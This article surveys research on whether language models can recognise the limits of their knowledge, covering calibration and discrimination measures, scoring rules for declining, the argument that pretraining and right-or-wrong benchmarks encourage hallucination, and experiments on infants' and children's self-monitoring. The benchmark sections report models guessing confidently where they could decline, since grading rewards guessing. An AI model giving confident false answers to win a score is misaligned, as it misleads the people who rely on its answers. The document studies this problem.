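# Whether language models can learn to recognise the limits of their own knowledge

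## What monitoring one's own knowledge means and how it is measured

Metacognition is psychologists' term for thinking about one's own thinking, such as judging how well one has learned a list or suspecting that a half-remembered name is wrong. It includes telling what one knows from what one does not, and acting on the difference. Psychologists have studied whether adults, children, patients with brain injuries and several other species can learn to do this. More recently, researchers have studied the same question in language models, which often give wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones.

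A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is in a given text, and it writes by picking one after another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build these models. In pretraining, they run the network on a very large body of text and adjust its weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to reduce its errors. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular use. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards some and penalises others so that the rewarded kind becomes more common.

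### Recall, monitoring and control

Recall is producing the answer to a question from memory or, in a model, from what training stored in its weights. Monitoring is judging how likely that answer is to be right, or whether one knows the answer at all. Control is acting on that judgement, for instance by answering, declining, asking for help or searching. Koriat (2000) distinguishes monitoring from control in much the same way, with control presumably using the results of monitoring.

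The scheme behind these terms comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides cognition into an object-level, where remembering happens, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction. Either can happen without the other. For example, Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that receives information about a system but has no power over it.

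In people, each part can fail by itself. Recall can fail while everything else works, as when a student cannot produce the answer, realises it and says so. Monitoring failed in Nelson and Narens's first experiments, in which people studied pairs of numbers and words and then judged which ones they would later recognise. The judgements were very consistent but had almost no value for predicting recognition. For a while the two psychologists compared their subjects' self-knowledge to a fun-house mirror, which gives a reliable but false image. They eventually concluded that a single brief look had not fixed the pairs in long-term memory firmly enough for anyone to monitor them. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reports that damage to the frontal lobes can also impair such judgements in patients who are not amnesic.

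Control can shift by itself too. Marijuana lowers the confidence people require before they answer. In recall tests they give more wrong answers but just as many right ones, and they claim no more or less readily that they would recognise an answer. Nelson and his colleagues found the opposite shift at high altitude on Mount Everest, where people gave fewer wrong answers and recalled as much as before.

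Poor monitoring also undermines control that otherwise works. Nelson and Leonesio told students to study each item until they were sure of getting everything right, and the students then recalled 49%. Nelson and Narens point out that people may judge their learning by what is still in short-term memory, which would produce this overconfidence.

The case of the spy has a parallel in language models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reports that models routinely answer questions that the available information does not settle, although a simple classifier can detect the problem in their internal activity. The parallel is imperfect because the researchers' classifier does the detecting, and a model may not use a signal that an outsider can read. Using the classifier to decide when a model should ask for clarification did not reliably improve the models'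 performance. Most of the remaining shortfall came from what the models did with the clarification they received.

### Unanswerable, unknown and sometimes known

"I don't know" can be the right reply for different reasons. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates what no human knows from what humans know but a particular model does not. Within the model's own knowledge, it separates facts the model can produce under every tested wording of the question from facts it can produce only under some. The survey counts a model as knowing a fact under a given wording if the model assigns the right answer a probability above a chosen cut-off.

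Questions that nobody can answer are a weak test of self-knowledge, because a model can learn to decline speculative or subjective questions by recognising their style. A question about an obscure date is a better test. A better-informed model should answer the same question, so a model can't decide whether to decline from the wording alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) builds its test on this difference. An earlier data set, SelfAware, used questions that are unanswerable in principle. The newer one includes questions about obscure facts, events after the end of the model's training data, and values withheld from a document given to the model.

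A learner may also get the same question right on some occasions and wrong on others. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o twenty times on each multiple-choice question, shuffling the order of the options, and recorded the share of runs with the right answer. If the model is right in 60% of runs, we can't simply say that it does or doesn't know the answer. The best it could do in advance is estimate a 60% chance of being right, which is why researchers treat confidence as a probability.

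### Calibration and discrimination in a worked example

Suppose two learners answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. Learner A reports 60% confidence in each answer. Learner B reports 90% confidence in each of the six right answers and 50% in each of the four wrong ones.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Suppose two models, A and B, each get 60% of their answers right. A states 60% confidence in every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated. B is miscalibrated because all of its answers at 90% confidence are right and none of its answers at 50% are. Its mean confidence of 74% is also higher than its 60% accuracy.

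Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers above each possible confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. Equivalently, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten questions yield 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, because its confidence is tied in every pair, while B scores 1 because it gives the right answer higher confidence every time.

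If both learners decline to answer whenever their confidence is below a threshold of 70%, A declines every question and B answers six, all correctly. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Coverage is the share of questions that a learner answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 60% | 90% |
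| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 60% | 50% |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 74% |
| Accuracy with no declining | 60% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage at a 70% threshold | 0% | 60% |
| Selective risk at a 70% threshold | undefined | 0% |
| Coverage at a 40% threshold | 100% | 100% |
| Selective risk at a 40% threshold | 40% | 40% |

At the 70% threshold, neither learner makes a mistake, but A avoids mistakes by answering no questions, so selective risk means little unless coverage is reported with it. B is poorly calibrated and has 50% confidence in its four wrong answers, so at the 40% threshold it gives all of them.

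B's fault is much easier to repair. Anyone with a record of B's past answers could relabel "90%" as 100% and "50%" as 0%, but relabelling A's single number cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The same holds for real systems. Terven and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-14B whether each of its own trivia answers was true, then rescaled the probabilities using a separate set of questions. Rescaling improved the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, from 0.314 to 0.189, but left the AUROC at 0.779.

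Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, nonetheless ranks A above B. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is zero for A and 26 percentage points for B. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, criticises the measure using a similar pair of imaginary models. One of them reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, so its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to trust. The Brier score reflects both properties and ranks B higher, with a score of 0.106 against 0.24 for A, where lower is better.

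Psychologists made the distinction long before language models existed, but they used a confusing number of names for it. Nelson and Narens distinguish relative from absolute accuracy, and note that the same data can show both perfect relative accuracy and overconfidence. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", a term that some language model researchers have adopted.

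### Asking for confidence and offering a way out

One of the two main ways to measure monitoring is to ask the subject directly. The subject answers a question and then rates their confidence in the answer, on a scale or as a percentage. Some experimenters have subjects bet on being right, which gives them a reason to report their confidence honestly. Others wait until the subject fails to recall an answer, then ask whether they would recognise it in a list. This judgement is called the feeling of knowing, and a recognition test afterwards shows whether it was accurate.

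An experimenter can ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, or can take a different measurement by reading the probability that the model gave to its answer. Stated confidence is mostly too high, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It can also be coarse. Cacioli cites a study in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

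The other way is the opt-out test, in which the subject may decline a trial or ask for help. It needs no verbal report, so it suits infants and animals. Fleming and Dolan mention dolphins, pigeons and monkeys that earn more by opting out when a decision is uncertain. A subject that gets 60% of questions right when forced to answer will still get about 60% right if it declines questions at random. If its accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer is well above the forced level, it has tended to decline questions it would have got wrong.

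A subject that declines difficult questions may not be monitoring its own knowledge. Long questions or unfamiliar topics may be harder for everybody, and a subject could learn to avoid them. Fleming and Dolan also stress that a declined trial leaves no answer to score, so nobody can tell whether declining was wise. Experimenters can avoid this second problem with language models by asking the same question again, because the model won't remember the first time. Kumaran and colleagues first asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to decline, and recorded its answers and confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining. Their analysis also included measures of each question's difficulty and content, to check whether these could explain the declining instead.

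An opt-out test measures monitoring and control together. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, and they left it out of the analysis. A rate that low could come from a model that cannot recognise its own errors, or from one that recognises them well but answers even when its confidence is very low.

Terven and colleagues show that the two methods can give very different results for the same model. When Qwen3-14B was told the threshold in its instructions and left to decide whether to answer, it answered 79.4% of the trivia questions and got 42.9% of those wrong. When the researchers instead applied the same thresholds to its rescaled true-or-false judgements, coverage fell to 20.2% and selective risk to 23.0%. Without the rescaling, this outside filter let through 71.0% of the questions, with 35.7% of those wrong, so much of the problem was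 overconfidence rather than a failure to choose when to answer.

Studies of children also give diverging results. Two- and three-year-olds will look for missing information or avoid an uncertain choice. Yet *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026) reviews standard tests in which children as old as six claim to know which toy is in a box when they have seen only that one of several went in. These children are in a state called partial ignorance, which means knowing the possibilities but not which of them is true.

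### Why comparisons need equal recall

Cacioli had four small open models answer trivia questions and kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest probability. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Gemma had the lower selective risk (the error rate among the kept answers) because it made fewer errors to begin with. But selecting by confidence raised Llama's accuracy more, by 26 points compared with 17 for Gemma. Comparing the models on selective risk alone would therefore wrongly suggest that Gemma was better at monitoring its knowledge.

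Discrimination scores have a related weakness. Fleming and Lau imagine someone guessing blindly between two options, who gets half the answers right by luck and cannot tell by introspection which ones. As the person gets better at the task, they have more evidence on which to base their confidence, and the AUROC tends to rise even if they use that evidence no more skilfully. A difference in AUROC between two children, or between two models, may therefore reflect only a difference in recall.

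One remedy is to adjust the difficulty until everyone gets the same share right. Where that is impractical, researchers can correct for performance with signal detection theory. Its basic measure, d′, describes how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If meta-d′ divided by d′ is 1, the ratings reflect all the evidence that went into the answers, while a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it is lost.

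The correction can reverse a ranking. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judging whether sentences were positive or negative with Mistral-Medium-2508 judging whether sentences came from speech or writing. DeepSeek had the higher AUROC, but Mistral had the higher ratio, which means it made better use of the weaker evidence it had.

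The ratio assumes a choice between two alternatives, and Cacioli argues that it breaks down for open questions, where a model can answer anything. Cacioli instead proposes measuring what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is removed by knowing the model's confidence. This measure still depends on accurate grading. In an earlier version of the study, the automatic grader rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, often because the right name appeared in a longer sentence. Correcting these errors changed the models' ranking.

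## Theory of when to decline, and why training rewards guessing

Someone who can estimate their chance of being right still has to decide whether it is high enough to answer. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Declining scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when p is greater than the threshold t = λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper dealt with the trade-off between errors and rejections in automatic recognition. The threshold depends only on the penalty, so it is the same for hard and easy questions. Difficulty matters only because it lowers p.

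### Equivalent ways of scoring

A test designer who prefers to choose the threshold first can solve t = λ/(1 + λ) for the penalty, which gives λ = t/(1 − t). Another option is to give partial credit for declining, with 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then p, so answering beats declining when p is greater than t.

These are all the same rule. Adding λ to each of the original scores and dividing by 1 + λ leaves 1 unchanged, turns 0 into t and turns −λ into 0. Adding a constant to every score, or dividing every score by the same positive number, never changes which choice has the higher expected score. However, the always-abstain baseline, the score of a system that declines every question, changes from 0 with penalties to t with partial credit.

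| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent credit for declining | Expected score for answering at p = 0.6, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Someone with exactly a 75% chance of being right then expects a score of 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, the same as for declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct formula but a penalty of 2 for this case, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. The version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the correct figure.

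Most tests of language models deduct nothing for a wrong answer. The threshold is then 0, so guessing is never worse than declining, and is better if there is any chance of being right. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average. To cancel this advantage, a test with k options must deduct 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer, which is a third of a point for four options. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than declining, whatever the test-taker believes. This is because one of the possible answers must be right, and if there are finitely many, they can't all have probability zero.

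### Scores that reward an honest probability

Chow's rule needs an estimate of p, and a test can also score that estimate directly, for example with the Brier score. Suppose the true probability is p and the learner reports q. The squared gap is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected score, where lower is better, is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Reporting the true probability is therefore better than reporting any other, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

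Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose a test penalises a learner by the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A learner with a 60% chance of being right then expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty, so it does better by exaggerating. The Brier score squares the difference, which makes the expected penalty 0.24 for the honest report and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

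The Brier score is closely linked to Chow's rule. Suppose a tester picks the threshold t at random between 0 and 1, counts the learner as answering whenever its reported confidence q is above t, and otherwise gives credit of t. The expected score averaged over all thresholds is pq + (1 − q²)/2. This equals (1 + p²)/2 − (q − p)²/2, so the best report is again p, the learner's actual chance of being right. With a single threshold, the report only has to fall on the same side of t as p. At t = 0.75, a learner with a 60% chance of being right loses nothing by reporting 10%, because it declines either way.

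Honest reporting does not reduce the second term of the Brier score, p(1 − p). Learner A in the earlier example honestly reported 60% for every answer and still scored 0.24. A can improve its score only by finding out which answers are more likely to be right.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements that language models produce. Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang trace them to two stages of training. Pretraining produces them even when the training text contains no errors. Later training reduces them but does not eliminate them, because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

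The first stage of the argument concerns base models, which have been through pretraining only. It links the task of writing valid text to the task of recognising it. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and suppose the training text contains only valid ones. Now make a test in which half the items are valid texts, with the same frequencies as in training, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model serves as the classifier: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem is that

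error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. When the classifier rejects valid texts, the training distribution puts some probability on texts below the cut-off. If δ is small, the model gives those texts about the same total probability. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and errors must account for the rest.

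Each birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about half a percentage point. Pretraining also tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could fit its training text better just by rescaling all the probabilities above the cut-off.

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mix of examples in the classification test. Wei Xing, in the Live Science article *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, attributes it to mistakes that accumulate as a model writes word by word, but the proof works for any way of assigning probabilities to texts.

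A second theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and let N be the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The third term can be large for small data sets. It is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million.

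The model may accurately reproduce facts that appear only once in its training data. The number of these facts matters because it indicates how many other facts never appear there. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate, in which the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new.

Including plenty of "I don't know" replies in the training text does not guarantee that a model will decline when it lacks the answer. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues construct a counterexample, a model that has memorised every answer in its training data. Given a new question, it declines as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its rate of declining matches the training distribution exactly, yet its error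 rate is close to s. The "I don't know" replies in the training text reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge, which may differ from the gaps in the model's.

The bound for facts seen once covers only one source of error. As it suggests, models rarely get national capitals wrong, because these appear many times in the training data. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these also tend to appear repeatedly. They suggest that the model itself may be poorly suited to this task. Counting letters is a clearer example, since models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters. In the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out as it reasons, counts letters reliably.

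### The theorems do not rule out declining

None of this shows that a finished model must state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that avoids them by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, using a calculator for arithmetic and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem allows for such a system because its replies don't match the frequencies of the training text, so its δ is large. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the work, says that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* answers the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that models can abstain.

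Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, and conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. This doesn't mean that good self-knowledge and truthfulness conflict, because δ depends on how closely a model's probabilities for whole texts match the training distribution. It doesn't measure whether 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right. A model can decline every question it would get wrong, and so depart a long way from its training text, while stating perfectly calibrated confidence in its answers.

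### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

The second stage of the argument concerns why falsehoods survive later training. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which use multiple-choice questions, SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still get only 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while an answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Several of the benchmarks also rely on language models to grade answers, and these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers.

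Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error does not measure hallucination, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have a calibration error of zero.

Scoring models by accuracy alone can favour one that guesses over one that declines, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini is more accurate, though it made more than three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 1 point and declining scored 0, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 points per question and o4-mini −0.56, both worse than a system that declined every question.

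When Kalai and colleagues told the models that only right answers counted and that they should always make their best guess, the order reversed, with GPT-5-mini getting 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The change also gives a rough check on how well GPT-5-mini judged when to decline. It answered an extra 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points in accuracy. If its earlier answers stayed about the same, only around 9% of the extra ones were right, compared with 43% of those it had originally chosen to give, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

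Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, finds the same incentive in four other widely used benchmarks and describes two ways it can affect models. Developers may compare finished models by their scores and release the one that guesses more. They may also train models directly on benchmark questions, such as GSM8K's mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning that rewards a correct number and gives nothing for declining. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K made models more likely to call software tools that were not available, although the training involved no tools.

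Training effects like this make the second stage plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different grading. Their survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks and adding the scoring rule to each question. For example, the rule could be that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that declining earns 75% of the credit. Some human exams, including India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, deduct marks for wrong answers and tell candidates so.

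Deducting points for wrong answers without telling the model the penalty would also discourage guessing, but the model would have to guess the threshold. Its score would then depend partly on whether its level of caution happened to suit the penalty. If the question states the threshold t, the best policy is always to answer when p, the probability of being correct, is above t. Testers can then vary t and check whether the model declines more often as t rises, without asking it for a confidence figure.

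The preprint's case for this was purely theoretical. For the *Nature* version, the researchers added the comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini and a case study of four frontier models. They also gave more emphasis to credit for declining, which they consider easier to understand than a penalty. The term "open rubric" replaced the preprint's "explicit confidence targets".

The case study examined whether different ways of grading would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. The safeguard has a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and judge whether the two answers agree. If they do, the model gives the first answer. Otherwise, it declines. The table shows each model's average score without and then with the safeguard.

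| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | No rule stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

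Under ordinary grading the safeguard lowers every model's score, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule is stated, the safeguard raises every score. The gain in the third column, however, comes from a different procedure. Where errors carry no penalty, the researchers replaced the safeguard with a procedure that picks the better of two answers and never declines, so that column shows only that a second attempt helps a little, not whether declining helps. The second column shows that a penalty for errors favours the safeguard even if nobody tells the model about the penalty.

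Merely stating the penalty of 1 raised all four scores, and Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models declined more as the threshold rose. But they still didn't decline enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. Terven and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, has similar trouble with a stated threshold.

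### Objections to the argument from incentives

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better incentives cannot work because of how language models are built. A model must always produce a next word, so in their view it never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how often words occur together, so a low probability indicates a lack of precedent in the text, not that the model recognises its own ignorance. They regard a learned "I don't know" as just another pattern of words.

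The first point proves little, since "I don't know" is also a sequence of words that a model can produce. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this, so the disagreement is about whether the pattern can follow the model's own errors closely enough to be useful. The evidence so far is against them. GPT-5-mini's choice of questions to decline was far better than random, and so were Qwen3-14B's judgements of its own trivia answers. A statistical signal can separate right answers from wrong ones without resembling human self-awareness.

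Their own evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to decline if a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. This shows that an outside check can be enough where someone has already compiled the relevant facts, but it does not rule out that something inside a model could do part of the same job.

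They are right, though, that a reward does not create information. With a penalty of 3, Learner B from the earlier example can score 6 points by declining the four questions it would get wrong. Learner A would score −6 by answering everything, so it does best by declining everything and scoring 0. Changing the penalty would not help A identify which four answers are wrong. A high penalty rewards a model with equally poor discrimination for declining every question, and training with penalties can produce this behaviour.

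Ravikumar similarly concludes that reforming benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient. He suggests counting right, wrong and declined answers separately, and publishing each model's rate of declining and its calibration alongside its accuracy. Reporting these figures would at least expose a model that improved its score by refusing indiscriminately.

Xing objects on commercial grounds, because he expects that users would soon leave ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. He attributes the 30% to Kalai and colleagues as a conservative estimate, but they give no such estimate. Their 20% figure for birthdays is a hypothetical example about base models. Xing's evidence about users comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements. A stated threshold partly addresses this concern, because users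 who want a best guess can ask for one.

He also argues that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is hard to justify for a free chatbot but worthwhile in medicine or finance. The safeguard in the case study does take extra computation, because it needs two answers and a comparison instead of a single answer. A model that could judge its first answer well would avoid most of that computation.

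Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Outside a test, a model has to infer from context how much an error would matter. Wrongly expanding an acronym does little harm, for example, but misstating how much weight a lift can carry could be dangerous. A scheme with only three outcomes also leaves out replies that fall between answering and declining, such as a guess labelled as a guess.

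## Experiments on what infants and young children know about their own knowledge

Chow's rule is useful only to someone who can estimate their own chance of being right. Developmental psychologists have looked for this ability in infants and young children with no training in judging their own knowledge, and the results depend heavily on the task. Eighteen-month-olds give up sooner on a wrong choice than on a right one, yet many five-year-olds still fail the toy-in-a-box tests of partial ignorance.

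Psychologists distinguish two forms of monitoring. Children show procedural monitoring when they act differently depending on how likely they are to be right, for example by searching longer or turning to a parent. They show explicit monitoring when they represent their own state of knowledge, as when a child says "I don't know where it is". An infant who turns to a parent may have only the procedural form, and much of the argument over these experiments is about whether that counts as self-knowledge.

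### Infants who ask for help

*Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, drew a curtain in front of the boxes for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds, then asked the infant to point to where the toy was. On some trials the experimenter instead hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could only guess.

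Half of the infants learned in two practice trials that they could get help by looking at their parent, who then pushed the right box forward. When these infants pointed to a box in the test, they chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the infants who had not learned about this option. Both groups pointed to the right box on about the same share of all trials, but the infants who could get help pointed to the wrong box less often. If they had asked for help at random, they would have given up right answers as well as wrong ones. If the parent's involvement had improved their accuracy by making the game more exciting, they should have pointed to the right box on more trials.

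The infants also asked more often when they had not seen the toy being hidden, and when the delay was longer. Their advantage remained when the researchers counted only trials on which the infants had seen the toy go under a box (69% compared with 57%), so they had not simply learned to ask whenever the curtain hid the toy.

The effect is based on few requests for help, about 1.4 per infant in a test of up to ten trials. Fourteen of the 40 infants who had learned about the option never used it. These 14 were 56% accurate, the same as the other group. They may have felt sure of every answer or not understood that help was available. The researchers excluded another 51 infants, most often because the infant would not point during practice.

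### Persistence after right and wrong choices

Infants ask for help before they answer, whereas *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016) examined what they do after they have chosen. In the first experiment, 29 infants aged 18 months played the same hiding game and received the box they pointed to. The toy was in a pocket they could not reach, so even infants who had chosen correctly could not find it. Infants searched longer when they had chosen the right box than when they had chosen the wrong one.

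A strong memory could explain this without any monitoring, since it would help infants both to choose the right box and to keep looking in it. Goupil and Kouider reply that search times should then have fallen as the delay grew and the memory faded, and they found no significant fall. With only 29 infants, this is weak evidence that search times did not fall. More tellingly, search times differed between right and wrong choices only after the 3-second delay, the only delay at which infants chose correctly more often than chance. This also rules out a clue from the hidden toy, such as a rattle, because it would have helped at every delay.

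In the second experiment, 22 infants of the same age received a box that they could not open. They could stay with their choice by asking a parent to open it, or they could reach for the other box. They stayed more often when their choice had been right, but again only after the short delay.

The third experiment tested 55 infants aged 12 months, who are too young to point reliably. A face flashed on one side of a screen for between 50 and 300 milliseconds, then reappeared clearly in the same place after a pause. Infants who had looked to the correct side waited there longer than those who had looked to the wrong side, but only if the first flash had lasted at least 200 milliseconds. With shorter flashes, they did no better than chance at finding the face.

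Electrodes on the infants' heads also picked up a larger negative voltage after wrong looks than after right ones. Adults produce a similar signal, the error-related negativity, about a tenth of a second after a mistake. The infants' signal appeared after about four-tenths of a second, a delay Goupil and Kouider attribute to immature connections in the brain. The researchers did not find the later positive signal that accompanies conscious awareness of an error in adults, although the infants' eye movements could have hidden it.

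### Help near a colour boundary

Older children can manage many more trials, so researchers can vary the difficulty in small steps. Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, adapted a test for monkeys into a computer game. The children were about four and a half years old on average, and 17 completed enough trials for the analysis. Each child sorted presents in 20 shades between blue and pink, giving the bluer ones to a boy mouse and the pinker ones to a girl mouse. A child who was unsure could give the present to a helper, who passed it to the right mouse. Every fifth present earned a sticker however the child had sorted it, so asking for help brought no extra reward.

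The children asked for help most often with shades near the middle of the range, where they also made the most mistakes. Across the 20 shades, the correlation between the share of correct answers and the share of requests for help was −0.49. They asked for help over roughly the middle third of the range, which is wider than the band in which adults and monkeys decline to answer in similar tests. Fifteen of the 17 children asked for help on at least a tenth of their trials, one asked once and one never asked.

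This experiment is weaker evidence of monitoring than the infant studies, even though its subjects were much older. The middle shades are hard for everyone, so a child could do well by treating them as a third colour that belongs to the helper. Happy and sad faces after each choice would have helped the child learn this rule. The evidence would be stronger if a child asked for help with a given shade only when she would have sorted it wrongly.

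### What else could explain opting out

In 2009 Robert Hampton, who studies memory in monkeys, described four reasons an animal might decline a trial. It may be responding to something visible in the task, such as a long delay or an in-between colour. It may be responding to its own behaviour, such as hesitation. It may decline by default, because no answer comes to mind strongly enough to compete with the option of declining. Or it may have access to a private state, such as the strength of a memory. Only the last counts as introspection, but all four can make an animal decline more often on hard trials.

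Goupil and colleagues address two of these alternatives. The first is that infants learned to link long delays with failure. Such learning takes practice, but each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and requests for help did not become more frequent as the test went on. The second is that infants declined by default, turning to a parent when no memory prompted them to point. Infants in the group without the help option sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often on hard trials. This reply is less convincing because those infants had not learned that a look would bring the toy, so they had less reason to turn to a parent when they could not remember where it was.

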